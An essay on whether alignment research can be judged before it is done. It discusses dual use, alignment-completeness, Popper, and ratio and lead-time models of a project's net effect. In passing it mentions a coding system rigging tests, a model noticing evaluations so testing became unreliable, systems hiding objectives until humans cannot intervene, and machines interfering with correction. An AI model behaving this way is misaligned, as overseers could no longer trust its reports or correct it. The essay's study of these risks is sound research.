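# Judging in advance whether research helps alignment, and the cost of converting results between safety and capabilities

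## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and capabilities research aims to make them able to do more. Charities, governments and companies that fund alignment research often want to avoid speeding up capabilities, because the danger they hope to prevent is a very capable system with the wrong aims. But many projects advance both, and funders have to choose which projects to support before anyone has done the work.

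Someone on an internet forum of alignment researchers asked whether we can tell how much a given piece of research contributes to alignment and how much to capabilities, or whether we need an aligned AI first. The asker had heard that the task might be "alignment-complete", meaning that nobody can solve it before solving the alignment problem itself. The asker gave this idea a credence of 0.2 but admitted to having few arguments. The main argument against it was that grantmakers, foundations, safety labs and individual researchers already choose which research to fund or pursue, so they must have some usable rule of thumb. This argument is weaker than it looks, because people who have to choose will do so even if they have no good way of choosing.

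The asker's other, more useful thought is that everything depends on how hard it is to convert a result from one use to the other, and on what people then do with it. Some "compute research" might be useless for alignment, and some might be the reverse. The asker probably used the phrase to mean capabilities research in general. That reading deserves an answer, and so does the literal one, work on the computation that AI runs on, which is narrower and raises difficulties of its own.

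### Properties of systems, and labels for research

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend, including where nobody can check. Its capabilities are what it can do across many tasks, whatever anyone uses it for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, makes a similar distinction, defining alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Two coding systems can be equally good at writing software but differ in alignment if one writes the program its user wanted and the other rigs the tests so that a broken program passes.

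Not everyone accepts the split between alignment and capabilities. The opening post of *Alignment and capabilities*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of chess programs. Programmers intend these programs to win, so one that wins more often is both more capable and closer to what they intended. A commenter replied by defining alignment in terms of what the AI is *trying* to do. Under that definition, a weak chess program that is trying to win is perfectly aligned but bad at chess.

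I think most people would find that natural enough for chess, but it has a price.

A system's aims have to be inferred rather than counted like a program's wins, and inferring them is harder when the system can tell it is being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the evaluation group Apollo Research tested Anthropic's model Claude 4.6, the model remarked so often that it might be in a test that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not give reliable evidence of alignment.

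The word "alignment" also covers several different ideals. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, separate three of them:

- Task Reliability: a system is aligned if it does what we want it to do, and anything short of the most competent output counts as misalignment.
- Social Judiciousness: a system is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create or worsen undesirable trends in society.
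- Takeover Avoidance: a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. The fear is of a very capable system that hides its objective until humans can no longer interfere.

Under Task Reliability, nearly every gain in capabilities is also a gain in alignment, so the forum question hardly arises. The definition above keeps the intentions of developers and users as the target, but it also covers the cases that nobody can check, which are the ones that worry people who fear a takeover. Under this definition, a system can become much more useful without becoming any more aligned.

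The words "alignment" and "capabilities" fit research less well than they fit AI systems. A paper doesn't pursue anything, so calling it "alignment research" describes either its purpose or its consequences, which can differ. Bengio and colleagues go by purpose when they limit their subject to research on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) goes by what researchers have to demonstrate, which is what a system can do in mainstream AI and what nobody can make it do in alignment. Both tests are workable, but a funder can't use either to predict what will happen once the results are published.

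Scalable oversight shows the trouble. The name covers methods that help people check AI outputs which they could not judge unaided. Such methods can catch misbehaviour, which is an alignment purpose if anything is. But a tool that finds mistakes in a model's answers can also clean up the data on which the next model trains. Critic models have found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that carried a "flawless" rating. Sorted by purpose, the work is alignment research; sorted by consequences, it is both. (A good deal of machine-learning work is neither, because it improves performance in one narrow domain and has little bearing on anything else.)

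### Compute research and the cost of conversion

Compute research is work that provides more usable computation for AI or makes better use of it. It includes chip design, more efficient training methods, and studies of how performance changes as models grow.

The commenter in *Alignment and capabilities* considers faster and cheaper chips a clear case of capabilities progress that is not alignment progress. The original poster objected that chips had improved alignment, because GPT-4 gives users what they want more often than GPT-3 did, mainly due to more compute. This objection mostly fails if alignment is about what a system is trying to do, because better answers may show only that GPT-4 is more capable.

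A better reason to doubt that compute serves only capabilities is that alignment researchers need it too. In the discussion of *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities*, a 2026 post about whether to speed up the AI abilities that alignment research depends on, one commenter gave compute and access to models top priority for any plan to hand safety research over to AI systems. Whether a faster chip helps alignment therefore depends on who gets it and what they run on it, and the chip's designer usually controls neither.

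Conversion cost is the money, labour, computation and time needed to adapt a result from its original purpose to the other one, whether from safety to capabilities or the reverse. It can be close to zero. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* describes how this might happen: researchers find a technique that draws a single narrow ability out of a model, and AI companies, seeing it work, use it to draw out many others. The cost is near the other extreme for abstract work on what it would mean for an AI to share human values, since a product team would struggle to do anything with it. The cost can also differ between the two directions.

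Even an easy conversion won't happen unless somebody wants the result, and a company that expects large revenues may pay for a difficult conversion that a small research group could never afford. The asker was therefore right to mention use as well as difficulty.

### Three meanings of "dual use"

"Dual use" was an ambiguous term before alignment researchers adopted it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) notes that some definitions refer to items with both commercial and military applications, and others to technologies with both beneficial and harmful purposes. The term has at least three meanings in discussions of AI.

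The broadest meaning of "dual-use" concerns what people can do with a technology as it stands. Nuclear technology, for example, can supply electricity or bombs. Alignment methods are also dual-use in this sense because they are "purpose-agnostic tools", as *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues. The training that stops a model from spreading hate speech could also stop it from discussing whatever a government wants to suppress. The model need not become any more capable to follow a censor's intentions. Read loosely, this meaning covers almost everything, so *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) considers a stricter test, which is a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malicious or negligent use.

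Alignment researchers often use the term differently, for research whose results advance both alignment and capabilities. This is its meaning in the forum question, and it doesn't include harm. If safety research raises general capabilities as a side effect, that gain is a capabilities externality, whether or not it causes harm.

In the remaining sense, a result is dual-use if it is an important prerequisite for both good and bad later technologies. A technology is good if having it without the work of developing it would raise the chances of ending up with aligned superintelligent AI, and bad if it would lower them. For example, one group may need robustness, the ability of a system to cope with unusual inputs, as a component of an aligned system, while another uses it to make a system competent in new domains and ignores the rest of the alignment plan. Which use matters more depends on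 what everyone else in the field is doing, so a harmless result could become dangerous within a decade.

These meanings are easy to confuse. A method could help a censor without speeding up capabilities, or raise a test score today without bringing dangerous AI any closer.

### Four judgements, from easy to hard

Research can be judged *ex ante*, before anyone has done it, or *ex post*, after its effects are known, so far as they ever are. In either case, a funder may ask about the work's topic, its direct use, whether its net effect is good or bad (the sign), or how large that effect is (the size). Each of these questions is harder to answer than the one before it.

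For reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for making language models follow instructions, the answer differs at each level. People compare a model's responses and mark the ones they prefer, and training then makes similar responses more likely. OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

The topic is alignment, as anyone could have learned from a proposal before the first experiment. The InstructGPT team, whom Jha and colleagues quote, complained that language models produced untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text and were therefore "not aligned with their users".

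When used directly, the research helps both alignment and capabilities. A model that does as people ask is closer to what alignment researchers want, and it is also what a company needs to sell a chatbot. A funder could have foreseen this too, by asking who else would want such a model.

People disagree about whether the net effect is good or bad. *Dual-useness is a ratio*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that RLHF is both an alignment technique and a capabilities technique, but objects to the proportions. It argues that RLHF helps a lot with the alignment that a commercial product requires, but not much with the alignment that would keep a superintelligence from killing everyone. Whether someone sees the net effect as good or bad can also depend on the threat they have in mind. Jha and colleagues give the example of work that makes models state fewer falsehoods. People worried about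 misinformation will welcome it, but people worried about takeover may object unless specific countermeasures come with it, because it makes the system more competent.

A project also has a counterfactual effect, which is the difference it makes compared with what others would have done without it. If another laboratory would have developed the same method a year later, the project's counterfactual effect is the good or harm that comes from having the method a year earlier.

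The size of the effect is even harder to judge. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano defends his work on the method. The discussion of the essay includes the claim that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line", since imitation learning (training a model to copy examples of good answers) works nearly as well. A commenter found this baffling so soon after the success of ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT alone amounted to something like $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research and that most of its success was due to RLHF. The figure is one person's guess and should carry little weight as an estimate. Still, the two sides disagreed widely about how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT, even though they were judging it after its release.

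Hindsight can reveal who used a method and what they built with it, but we still have to guess whether the net effect was good or bad, and how large it was. The net effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if nobody had done the work, which we can't observe.

The forum question was about size, because it asked "how much". Funders can often manage without knowing the size, since they only need to know which of two proposals is better to choose between them. The argument that judgement must wait for aligned systems applies mainly to claims about sign and size, because people can identify a project's topic without an aligned AI.

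The 2026 dispute over *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* follows the same pattern. The post opposes efforts to make AI systems better at philosophical and conceptual reasoning so that they can help with alignment research, though its author is not confident that the net effect would be negative. In reply, a commenter who works on such efforts granted that they have some side effect on capabilities and that hastening the arrival of powerful AI is bad. Both know what the work is about and what it is for, but they disagree about how large the side effect is relative to the benefit.

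## The case that the judgement must wait for aligned systems

The argument for waiting is short enough to set out in full:

1. How much a result is worth for alignment depends on the route by which people eventually align AI.
2. Nobody knows that route until somebody has taken it.
3. So nobody knows how much a result is worth for alignment until then.

Whether a result helped alignment depends on the route, meaning the series of methods and discoveries that ends in an aligned system. If people align very capable AI by steadily improving the training methods that companies already use on language models, then a better way of collecting human feedback helped. But if alignment takes a mathematical theory of agency that nobody has yet, the same result did nothing for alignment and probably helped companies reach dangerous AI sooner.

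The argument works only if "worth" means the effect on our chances of ending up with aligned AI. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* points out that people tend to measure "alignment" and "capabilities" locally, with no firm connection to the chance of aligning a superintelligence. For example, a researcher can find out within a week whether a new method makes a chatbot give fewer harmful answers, without waiting for aligned systems.

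### What a proof of alignment-completeness would require

The word "alignment-complete" makes the argument sound like a theorem. It comes, at two removes, from computer science.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For example, finding a route that takes a van to forty addresses in under a hundred miles may be very hard, but anyone who has such a route can check it by adding up the miles. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a computer can quickly translate every other problem in NP into it. Computer scientists call such a translation a reduction. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP.

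Fanya Montalvo, a computer scientist, coined "AI-complete" in the 1980s by analogy with "NP-complete", and people have mostly used it to complain that a problem is hard. In 1991 the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, described AI-complete problems as "just too hard". LessWrong's *AI-complete* also says the term usually conveys how difficult a problem is, despite some attempts to define it mathematically.

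One of those attempts is Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, which imagines a "Human Oracle" that can do anything a human mind can. A problem is AI-complete if the oracle can solve it and a computer can quickly convert every other problem the oracle can solve into it. The Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, meets both conditions, because an examiner can ask any question that a human could answer. Yampolskiy argues that question answering is AI-complete too, because someone with a perfect question-answering machine could pass the Turing test by giving it each of the examiner's remarks as a question. Chess is not AI-complete, because a chessboard can't hold enough information to encode an arbitrary question.

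These proofs are only a few sentences long, but they have the right form, because each explains how to use a solution to one problem to solve another. Most claims of AI-completeness lack that step, so they show at most that a problem is very hard, not that solving it would give us general intelligence. People long called machine translation AI-complete, for example, because it seemed to need broad general knowledge, but nobody explained how to build a general intelligence out of a translation program. Programs then became good at translation by learning patterns from huge collections of translated text, well before anything like general intelligence existed.

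"Alignment-complete" also has a closer precursor. LessWrong's *FAI-complete* calls a problem Friendly AI-complete if solving it is equivalent to creating Friendly AI, an older name for a superintelligence that is safe and does good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early alignment researcher, gave the example of an AI that only answers questions. If it can correctly answer "What should I do?", its builders have already done the hard part of making a Friendly AI. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon similarly thought that building a "Nanny AI", a moderately superhuman system that would delay the arrival of anything smarter, could require solving every problem that Friendly AI involves. Both arguments are plausible but fall short of proof.

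Nobody has proved that evaluating research is at least as hard as alignment either. A proof would need exact statements of both problems, and researchers don't agree on how to state the alignment problem. The evaluation problem would take a proposal as input and give its effect as output. The proof would also need a reduction, which is a method for turning a perfect evaluator into an aligned AI.

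If a machine could give the exact effect of any proposal on the chance of aligned AI, its owners could feed it every proposal anyone can think of, carry out the best one, and then repeat the process with new proposals that build on what they had learned. They would have a good chance of finding a series of feasible projects that leads to alignment, if one exists. This recipe has gaps, such as the need for someone to think of the right proposals, but it suggests that judging every possible project exactly is about as hard as alignment itself.

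The argument from alignment-completeness does not extend to rough judgement. An evaluator that is right about two-thirds of the proposals funders actually receive could not be used to search for an aligned AI. Similarly, planning a van's route to forty addresses is an NP-complete problem, but delivery companies still plan decent routes every morning. So even with a real proof of alignment-completeness, funders could still guess, and some of their guesses could be good.

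### Why the route is hard to see

The premise that nobody knows the route has better support than the analogy with computer science. Important discoveries often connect fields in ways that nobody sees until the work has begun. Physicists studying the motions of stars and planets found laws that also apply on Earth, and Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led him to principles that apply to all living things. A real advance in understanding neural networks would probably also have many uses, and a funder reading the proposal would foresee only some of them.

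Alignment researchers also disagree about threat models, meaning how AI could cause great harm and how hard that would be to prevent. The harder someone thinks alignment is, the more likely they are to regard existing research as useless or harmful, as Yudkowsky does with most of it. Paul Christiano, by contrast, has defended both research on language-model agents and his own work on RLHF.

People disagree widely about how much extra time safety requires. One way to measure this is to compare how many years humanity would need to build AI with human-level general abilities if it waited until it was more than 95 per cent sure that the AI was safe with how many years it will take on the present course. People who dismiss the problem are in effect putting the ratio of the first number to the second at about 1. On one rough reckoning, leading AI companies have acted as if it were between 1.1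 and 1.5, and many researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, take seriously the possibility that it is 2 or more. If the present course takes ten years, safety needs one extra year at a ratio of 1.1 and ten extra years at a ratio of 2. A project that saves alignment researchers a year of work would close the whole gap at 1.1 but leave nine years at 2, and those nine years become harder to get if the project also speeds up capabilities.

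Even finished alignment research is hard to judge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that the field has many "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement errs systematically. The paper is about automating research with AI agents, but human researchers work on the same tasks. According to a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, capabilities are easier to check because progress eventually appears in revenue or the production of chips and electricity, whereas only fallible human judgement can assess alignment. A funder might therefore learn fairly soon how a project affected capabilities but remain unsure for much longer how it affected alignment.

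If people's judgement of alignment is unreliable, that is a good reason for humility, but it is also a problem for anyone who recommends waiting for aligned systems. Their judgement will still be unreliable when someone announces that a system is aligned.

### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper offered a more general reason to doubt that anyone can foresee the route. His target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was the belief that social science can discover laws of history and use them to foretell its next stages, as Marxists hoped to do. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out Popper's argument in five steps:

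1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history to match theoretical physics.
5. So historicism, which aims at such a theory, collapses.

McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because the population was growing and resources were finite. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about producing food and managing land.

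This case depends on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper found the claim convincing in itself: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* illustrates this with the internet. If someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957, not a future discovery. By the same reasoning, someone who could state exactly which ideas will align a superintelligence would already have those ideas. Popper conceded that his informal argument is not a logical proof. He said he had a formal proof, which he published in 1982, that no scientist or calculating machine can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

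Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the crucial step in Popper's argument is true only by definition. The essay compares Popper to a professor who tells his students that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. That reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The essay accepts that history will be full of surprises and denies only that logic can prove it. The objection to Popper is fair, but it does little to weaken the case for waiting, which depends only on there being surprises.

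The essay mentions a stronger point but sets it aside. Early in the twentieth century, some people predicted television without any idea how to build one. A funder likewise needs only the outline of a route to alignment. Sandberg (2021), in *Popper vs macrohistory*, also holds that Popper's critique goes too far.

Popper limited his argument by allowing that social scientists can predict that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. McDonough suggests that an economist might forecast what a particular tax cut will do to growth over the next year, but not over the next fifty. Much of what a funder needs is a conditional prediction of this kind, such as that a project will help if alignment comes from improving today's training methods. Popper's argument applies to how likely that condition is, not to whether the project would help if it were met. But people can assign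 a probability to a discovery that they couldn't make themselves.

### What else the argument would rule out

The same argument would apply equally well to a cure for Alzheimer's disease. If the value of a result depends on the route to the cure, and nobody knows that route until somebody has taken it, then nobody can know what any grant is worth until the cure exists. A funder who believed this would have no reason to prefer a trial of a promising drug to a trial of one chosen at random.

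The mistake in this argument is to assume that because we don't know the route to aligned systems, we know nothing about it. Medical researchers don't know how they will cure Alzheimer's, but they know enough about brains to rule out most of the approaches that won't work.

Medicine has advantages that alignment lacks. Researchers can observe whether patients recover, use control groups to estimate what would have happened without the drug, and learn from a long record of earlier cures. A bad medical grant also tends to waste money, whereas a bad alignment grant might hasten the arrival of dangerous AI. The comparison still shows that research can be judged in advance, but not that alignment funders do it well.

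Even if the argument is sound and nobody knows how much a result is worth, funders can often still choose between projects. If two projects would produce the same safety tool and one would also publish a recipe for training stronger models, the one without the recipe looks better on nearly any account of how alignment happens. To rule out rankings, a defender of waiting would have to show that the order reverses on some routes to alignment and that those routes are likely enough to matter, which is true for some pairs of projects.

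Some work might even be valuable on every route. *The hard core of alignment is robustifying RL* claims that all approaches to alignment face the same obstacle. What a person wants is too complicated to write down, so a machine has to learn it by interacting with people. But a machine competent enough to do this is also competent enough to interfere when people try to correct its training. If every route has to get past this obstacle, progress on it is valuable whichever route people take, and the premise that the value of work depends on the route is false for work of that kind. The post acknowledges, though, that researchers disagree about what the hard part of alignment is, and one commenter believes there are several core problems.

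Aligned systems would not fully settle the judgement, although the words "until then" imply that they would. Suppose that an aligned superintelligence exists in 2040 and everyone accepts that it is aligned. Historians could trace which results its builders used, but they could not observe what would have happened without each project, just as we cannot for RLHF today. Failed projects would be even harder to assess, because a failure can still help people by warning them off the same approach. The superintelligence could presumably make much better estimates than we can, but they would still depend on theories about what people would otherwise have done.

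If AI turns out badly misaligned, there may also be nobody left to judge the projects that contributed most to the disaster.

Nobody will ever be certain of a project's worth, even after aligned systems exist. If a well-founded estimate is enough, aligned systems would improve the estimates, and the useful question is how good they can be now.

### Summing over theories of alignment

One commenter in the original forum thread accepts that the task is alignment-complete, because a good answer requires a complete theory of how alignment happens, but recommends guessing anyway. Since nobody knows which theory is right, the commenter says the estimate should consider several theories of how people will build and align powerful AI, and somehow add them up.

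The reply doesn't explain how to do the adding, but the obvious way is to calculate an expected value by scoring the project under each theory, multiplying each score by the probability that the theory is true, and summing the results. The scores need a common unit, such as hundredths of a percentage point in the chance that superintelligent AI turns out aligned. The following example uses invented numbers. Project A is a better method of training models on human feedback, and Project B is a tool for detecting when a model is hiding what it is doing. On one theory, improvements to today's training methods are enough to align AI. On another, alignment needs a new theory that will take many years to develop, so anything that speeds up capabilities is harmful. On the third, AI will turn out aligned whether or not anyone does either project.

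| | Today's methods are enough | A new theory is needed | Neither project matters | Total at credences 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total at credences 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | +2 | −5 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| Project B | +3 | +1 | 0 | +1.8 | +2.0 |

With the first set of credences, Project A gains 0.5 × 2 = 1 from the theory that today's methods are enough and loses 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 from the theory that they aren't, for a total of −0.5. If 0.1 of credence moves from the pessimistic theory to the optimistic one, the total becomes +0.2. The sign changes when credence in the optimistic theory reaches about 0.57, if the credence that neither project matters stays at 0.2. Nobody can defend a probability about the future of alignment to within seven percentage points, so an honest funder can't say whether Project A is good or bad.

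Project B has positive expected value as long as either of the first two theories gets some credence. It also does at least as well as Project A under every theory, so a funder can rank the two without using the credences.

Rankings aren't always so easy. A Project C that scored +1, +4 and 0 would certainly be worth doing, but whether it beats Project B depends on the credences. B has the higher expected score, 1.8 to 1.7, if the credences are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but C leads by 2.0 to 1.6 if they are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

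The scores can change as well as the credences. According to the forum reply, every estimate must include a term for how fast the same capabilities would advance without the project, and this is the biggest factor in people's decisions to do dual-use work. Suppose Project A's −5 consists of 1 point of benefit and 6 points of harm from faster capabilities. If other laboratories would have caused 4 of those 6 points anyway, the score under that theory is −1, and the total at the original credences rises from −0.5 to +0.7. The reply also warns about motivated reasoning, because researchers who want to work on something exciting and lucrative will be tempted to overestimate how much it helps alignment relative to capabilities. The same motive makes it easy for them to believe that someone else would have done the project anyway.

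The calculation also depends on having a complete list of theories. Popper's point has some force here, since the true route may depend on an idea that nobody has had. Suppose the last 0.2 of credence belongs to such unknown theories rather than to the optimistic one in the table. There is then no reason to assume a score of zero, and Project B's total is no longer guaranteed to be positive. At the original credences, though, the total would turn negative only if the project's average score under the unknown theories were worse than −9, and a funder can reasonably doubt that a tool for catching deceptive models would do that much harm. Project A has a much smaller margin. At the second set of credences, where its total is +0.2, an average score worse than −1 under the unknown theories would make it harmful.

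The argument for waiting therefore holds for projects like A, because a funder who backs one is betting on a theory of alignment, however careful the arithmetic. It fails for projects like B, because a funder can judge now, with reasonable confidence, whether the net effect is positive or negative.

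## Models of a project's net effect: ratios and time

The scores for Projects A and B were made up. A funder who wanted real ones would need a model of how a project changes the chance that alignment is solved before dangerous AI arrives. Several people have built small models of this kind, which can give opposite results for the same project.

These models all put numbers on differential technological development, the idea that people should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that make us safer. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The idea is easy to apply to a project that advances only one kind of technology. Dual-use research advances both, so someone has to decide how much added safety makes up for speeding up the dangerous kind.

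### The ratio test

*FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (Gooen and Shovelain, 2015) compares two amounts of unfinished research. F (for "friendly") is the alignment research left to do. G (for "general") is the research left before someone can build an AGI, meaning an AI that can do every intellectual task a human can. The units are vague, but one unit of F is supposed to be comparable to one unit of G. In this model, the AI will be friendly if the world finishes F first and unfriendly if it finishes G first.

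The friendliness ratio, f, is F divided by G. If F is 2000 and G is 200, then f is 10, and the world has to do more than ten units of alignment research for every unit of capabilities research for alignment to finish first.

Suppose a project produces *a* units of alignment research and *c* units of capabilities research. It leaves F − a and G − c still to do, and it has helped if the new ratio is lower than the old one:

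(F − a) / (G − c) < F / G

Multiply this out, cancel the terms that appear on both sides, and the condition becomes

a / c > F / G = f

So a project passes if its ratio of alignment to capabilities is higher than the world's. Equivalently, its leakage ratio, c/a, must be below 1/f. The condition is also equivalent to a/F > c/G, which means the project must do a larger share of the remaining alignment work than of the remaining capabilities work.

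In Gooen and Shovelain's example, 2000 units of alignment research (F) and 200 units of capabilities research (G) remain, and an organisation is choosing among three imaginary projects. For each unit of capabilities research, a rat simulation yields 6 units of alignment research, a mathematics paper yields 11, and technical advocacy yields 14. The paper and the advocacy pass. The rat simulation fails, although most of what it produces is alignment research, because 6 units are only 0.3 per cent of the remaining alignment work, while 1 unit is 0.5 per cent of the remaining capabilities work. If only 20 units of capabilities research remain, f (F/G) rises from 10 to 100, and even a project that yields 20 units of alignment research per unit of capabilities research makes things worse.

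Now suppose F is 1000. Then f is 5, the rat simulation does 0.6 per cent of the remaining alignment work, and it passes. The verdict changes when F is 1200. Nobody knows whether 1000 or 2000 is nearer the truth, and people who disagree about how much extra time safety needs are disagreeing about much the same thing. The verdict therefore depends on the number that people know least about. The ratios are still useful for comparing projects, because the mathematics paper passes whenever the rat simulation does.

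The verdict on a project can also change while the project is shelved. If the world does 20 units of capabilities research a year and no alignment research, G falls to 100 within five years and f rises to 20, so all three projects would fail.

The LessWrong post that objected to RLHF's proportions uses a looser ratio, of how much a project improves our chances of success to how much it shortens timelines (the time left until powerful AI). It sets no threshold for an acceptable ratio. It mainly warns that people who join OpenAI to work on alignment will, by default, look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for one just good enough to justify to their acquaintances. According to the post, researchers who have many ideas and drop them easily are likely to achieve better ratios than those committed to one big idea. That seems right, and a funder can follow this advice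 without knowing F.

### A venture that has to finish first

Gooen and Shovelain also consider a group that wants to guarantee a friendly AI, and ask how much research it would have to do each year. Let F′ and G′ be the yearly output of alignment and capabilities research, with *i* for work inside the venture and *e* for work outside it. If these rates stay constant, the number of years until each pile is finished is

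years to alignment = F / (F′ᵢ + F′ₑ)

years to AGI = G / (G′ᵢ + G′ₑ)

The venture needs the top number to be smaller than the bottom one. Rearranging gives

F′ᵢ > f·G′ᵢ + (f·G′ₑ − F′ₑ)

The term f·G′ᵢ is the loss from the venture's own leaks. The bracketed part is a disadvantage created by everyone else, which the venture would face even if it leaked nothing.

Suppose f is 10, and the rest of the world produces 10 units of capabilities research a year and a negligible amount of alignment research. The handicap is 100 units of alignment research a year, so a venture with perfect secrecy has to do ten times as much alignment research as the rest of the world does capabilities research. If it leaks 0.05 units of capabilities research for each unit of alignment research, half of its output only offsets its own leaks, and it needs 200 units a year. At a leakage ratio of 0.09 it needs 1000. At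 0.1 it can never succeed, however large it grows, because its leaks cancel out all of its alignment research.

Gooen and Shovelain call these numbers "a bit depressing". They suggest improving them by keeping risky results among organisations that work on alignment, since leaked knowledge counts only if it reaches the people who will build the AGI.

The model assumes that both piles have a definite size, that whichever is finished first determines what kind of AI we get, that research rates stay fairly constant, and that research inside and outside the venture do not affect each other. In the comments, Gooen called the second of these "the most controversial, and hopefully false" assumption. He said the model isn't very useful if people have a long time to work on an AGI while it develops.

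The assumption that the venture doesn't affect outsiders is also doubtful. An impressive demonstration can draw money into capabilities research everywhere, which raises G′ₑ even if the venture publishes no methods.

Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the model gets the relation between the two piles wrong. She saw alignment research as the search for what computer scientists call a reduction, here a way to turn a method for building an AGI into a method for building a friendly AI. Her example was a proposal by Paul Christiano, which reinforcement learning (training by reward) might be able to carry out. If the proposal worked, any advance in reinforcement learning would also help people build the friendly version. She expected finding a reduction to take less work than building an AGI, and thought nobody had tried hard enough to rule out that twenty very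 good mathematician-philosophers could find one in twenty years.

Gooen replied that in this case F is the work of finding the reduction, and that it would be excellent news if F were small. This keeps the formula valid but leaves out the capabilities research that a friendly AI would still need once the reduction was found. Taylor then suggested splitting the problem into two stages. The first, finding the reduction, should leak little. The second, building the AI that the reduction calls for, may take more capabilities than building an unfriendly AI would. This stage leaks so much that the means to build an unfriendly AI will almost certainly exist first. She concluded that someone would have to develop those capabilities in secret and not leave them unused for long. Gooen doubted that anyone could keep such a secret for more than about twenty years.

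If Taylor is right, a better reinforcement learning method is pure leakage before the reduction exists and a necessary part of the solution afterwards, so its ratio can't be calculated from the method alone.

### Counting in years

If the outcome depends only on whether alignment is solved before dangerous AI can be built, a natural measure is lead time in years. Lead time is the date when dangerous AI can be built minus the date when alignment is solved, so a positive lead time is good.

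Suppose again that F = 2000 and G = 200, and that the world does 20 units a year of each kind of research. Dangerous AI is then 10 years away and alignment is 100 years away, a lead time of −90 years. A project like the rat simulation, with 6 units of alignment and 1 of capabilities, brings alignment forward to 99.7 years and dangerous AI to 9.95, so the lead time becomes −89.75 years. The project fails the ratio test even though it narrows the gap by three months.

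In general, a project improves lead time if

a / F′ > c / G′

and neither F nor G appears in this condition. The funder compares how many months of the alignment field's output the project is worth with how many months of the capabilities field's output. Here the answer is 3.6 months against 0.6. The two kinds of research don't even need a common unit.

The ratio test compares a/c with F/G, and the lead-time criterion compares it with F′/G′. The two thresholds are equal exactly when the race is level, and the gap between them grows as alignment falls behind. This is why the tests give such different results for a race that alignment is losing by 90 years.

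In such a race, however, three months make no difference to who wins. A project can change the winner only if the finish is close, so a funder should ask what might make it close. F might be much smaller than people feared, or governments might agree on a very long pause in capabilities research. In either case, the rates are still 20 and 20 while the work is going on, and the project helps. But alignment research might instead grow tenfold, to 200 units a year, so that both piles would be finished in 10 years. The project's 6 units of alignment research would then make alignment finish only 11 days sooner, while its 1 unit of capabilities research would make capabilities finish 18 days sooner, so alignment would lose by a week instead of tying.

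The ratio test suits a funder who thinks alignment research can succeed only by expanding enormously, while the lead-time criterion suits one who hopes that the problem is easy or that there will be a pause.

Lead time can also make harmful projects look good when hardly anyone works on alignment. If the field produces only 2 units a year, a project that yields 1 unit of alignment and 5 of capabilities saves six months of alignment work and brings dangerous AI three months closer. The lead time improves from −990 years to −989.75. But alignment would still be finished almost a thousand years too late, so the project's only effect is that everyone has three months less to live before the disaster.

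### Work that more people can't speed up

*A note about differential technological development* (Soares, 2022) argues against treating units of research as interchangeable, as both tests do. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, occasionally met people who argued that although their research advanced capabilities, it was good on balance because it advanced alignment more. He thinks most work of this kind does more harm than good.

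In his toy model, alignment takes 1000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 are split into five-year pieces that many people can work on in parallel. The other 100 form four chunks that take 25 years each, because every step in a chunk depends on the one before it. The four chunks can run in parallel, but adding researchers can't shorten any of them.

If AGI is 26 years away, alignment would be finished with one year to spare. A project that completed all 900 years of the parallel work but brought AGI two years closer would make AGI arrive in 24 years, a year before alignment was finished. Soares calls such a trade "a death sentence".

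The project would easily pass the ratio test, since it does 90 per cent of the alignment work while shortening the time left before AGI by about 8 per cent. It would also seem to improve lead time if a funder estimated the date of alignment by dividing the remaining work by a constant rate. But the actual lead time falls from one year to minus one. Lead time is still the right measure here, but the funder has to calculate it from the longest chain of dependent steps, which project managers call the critical path.

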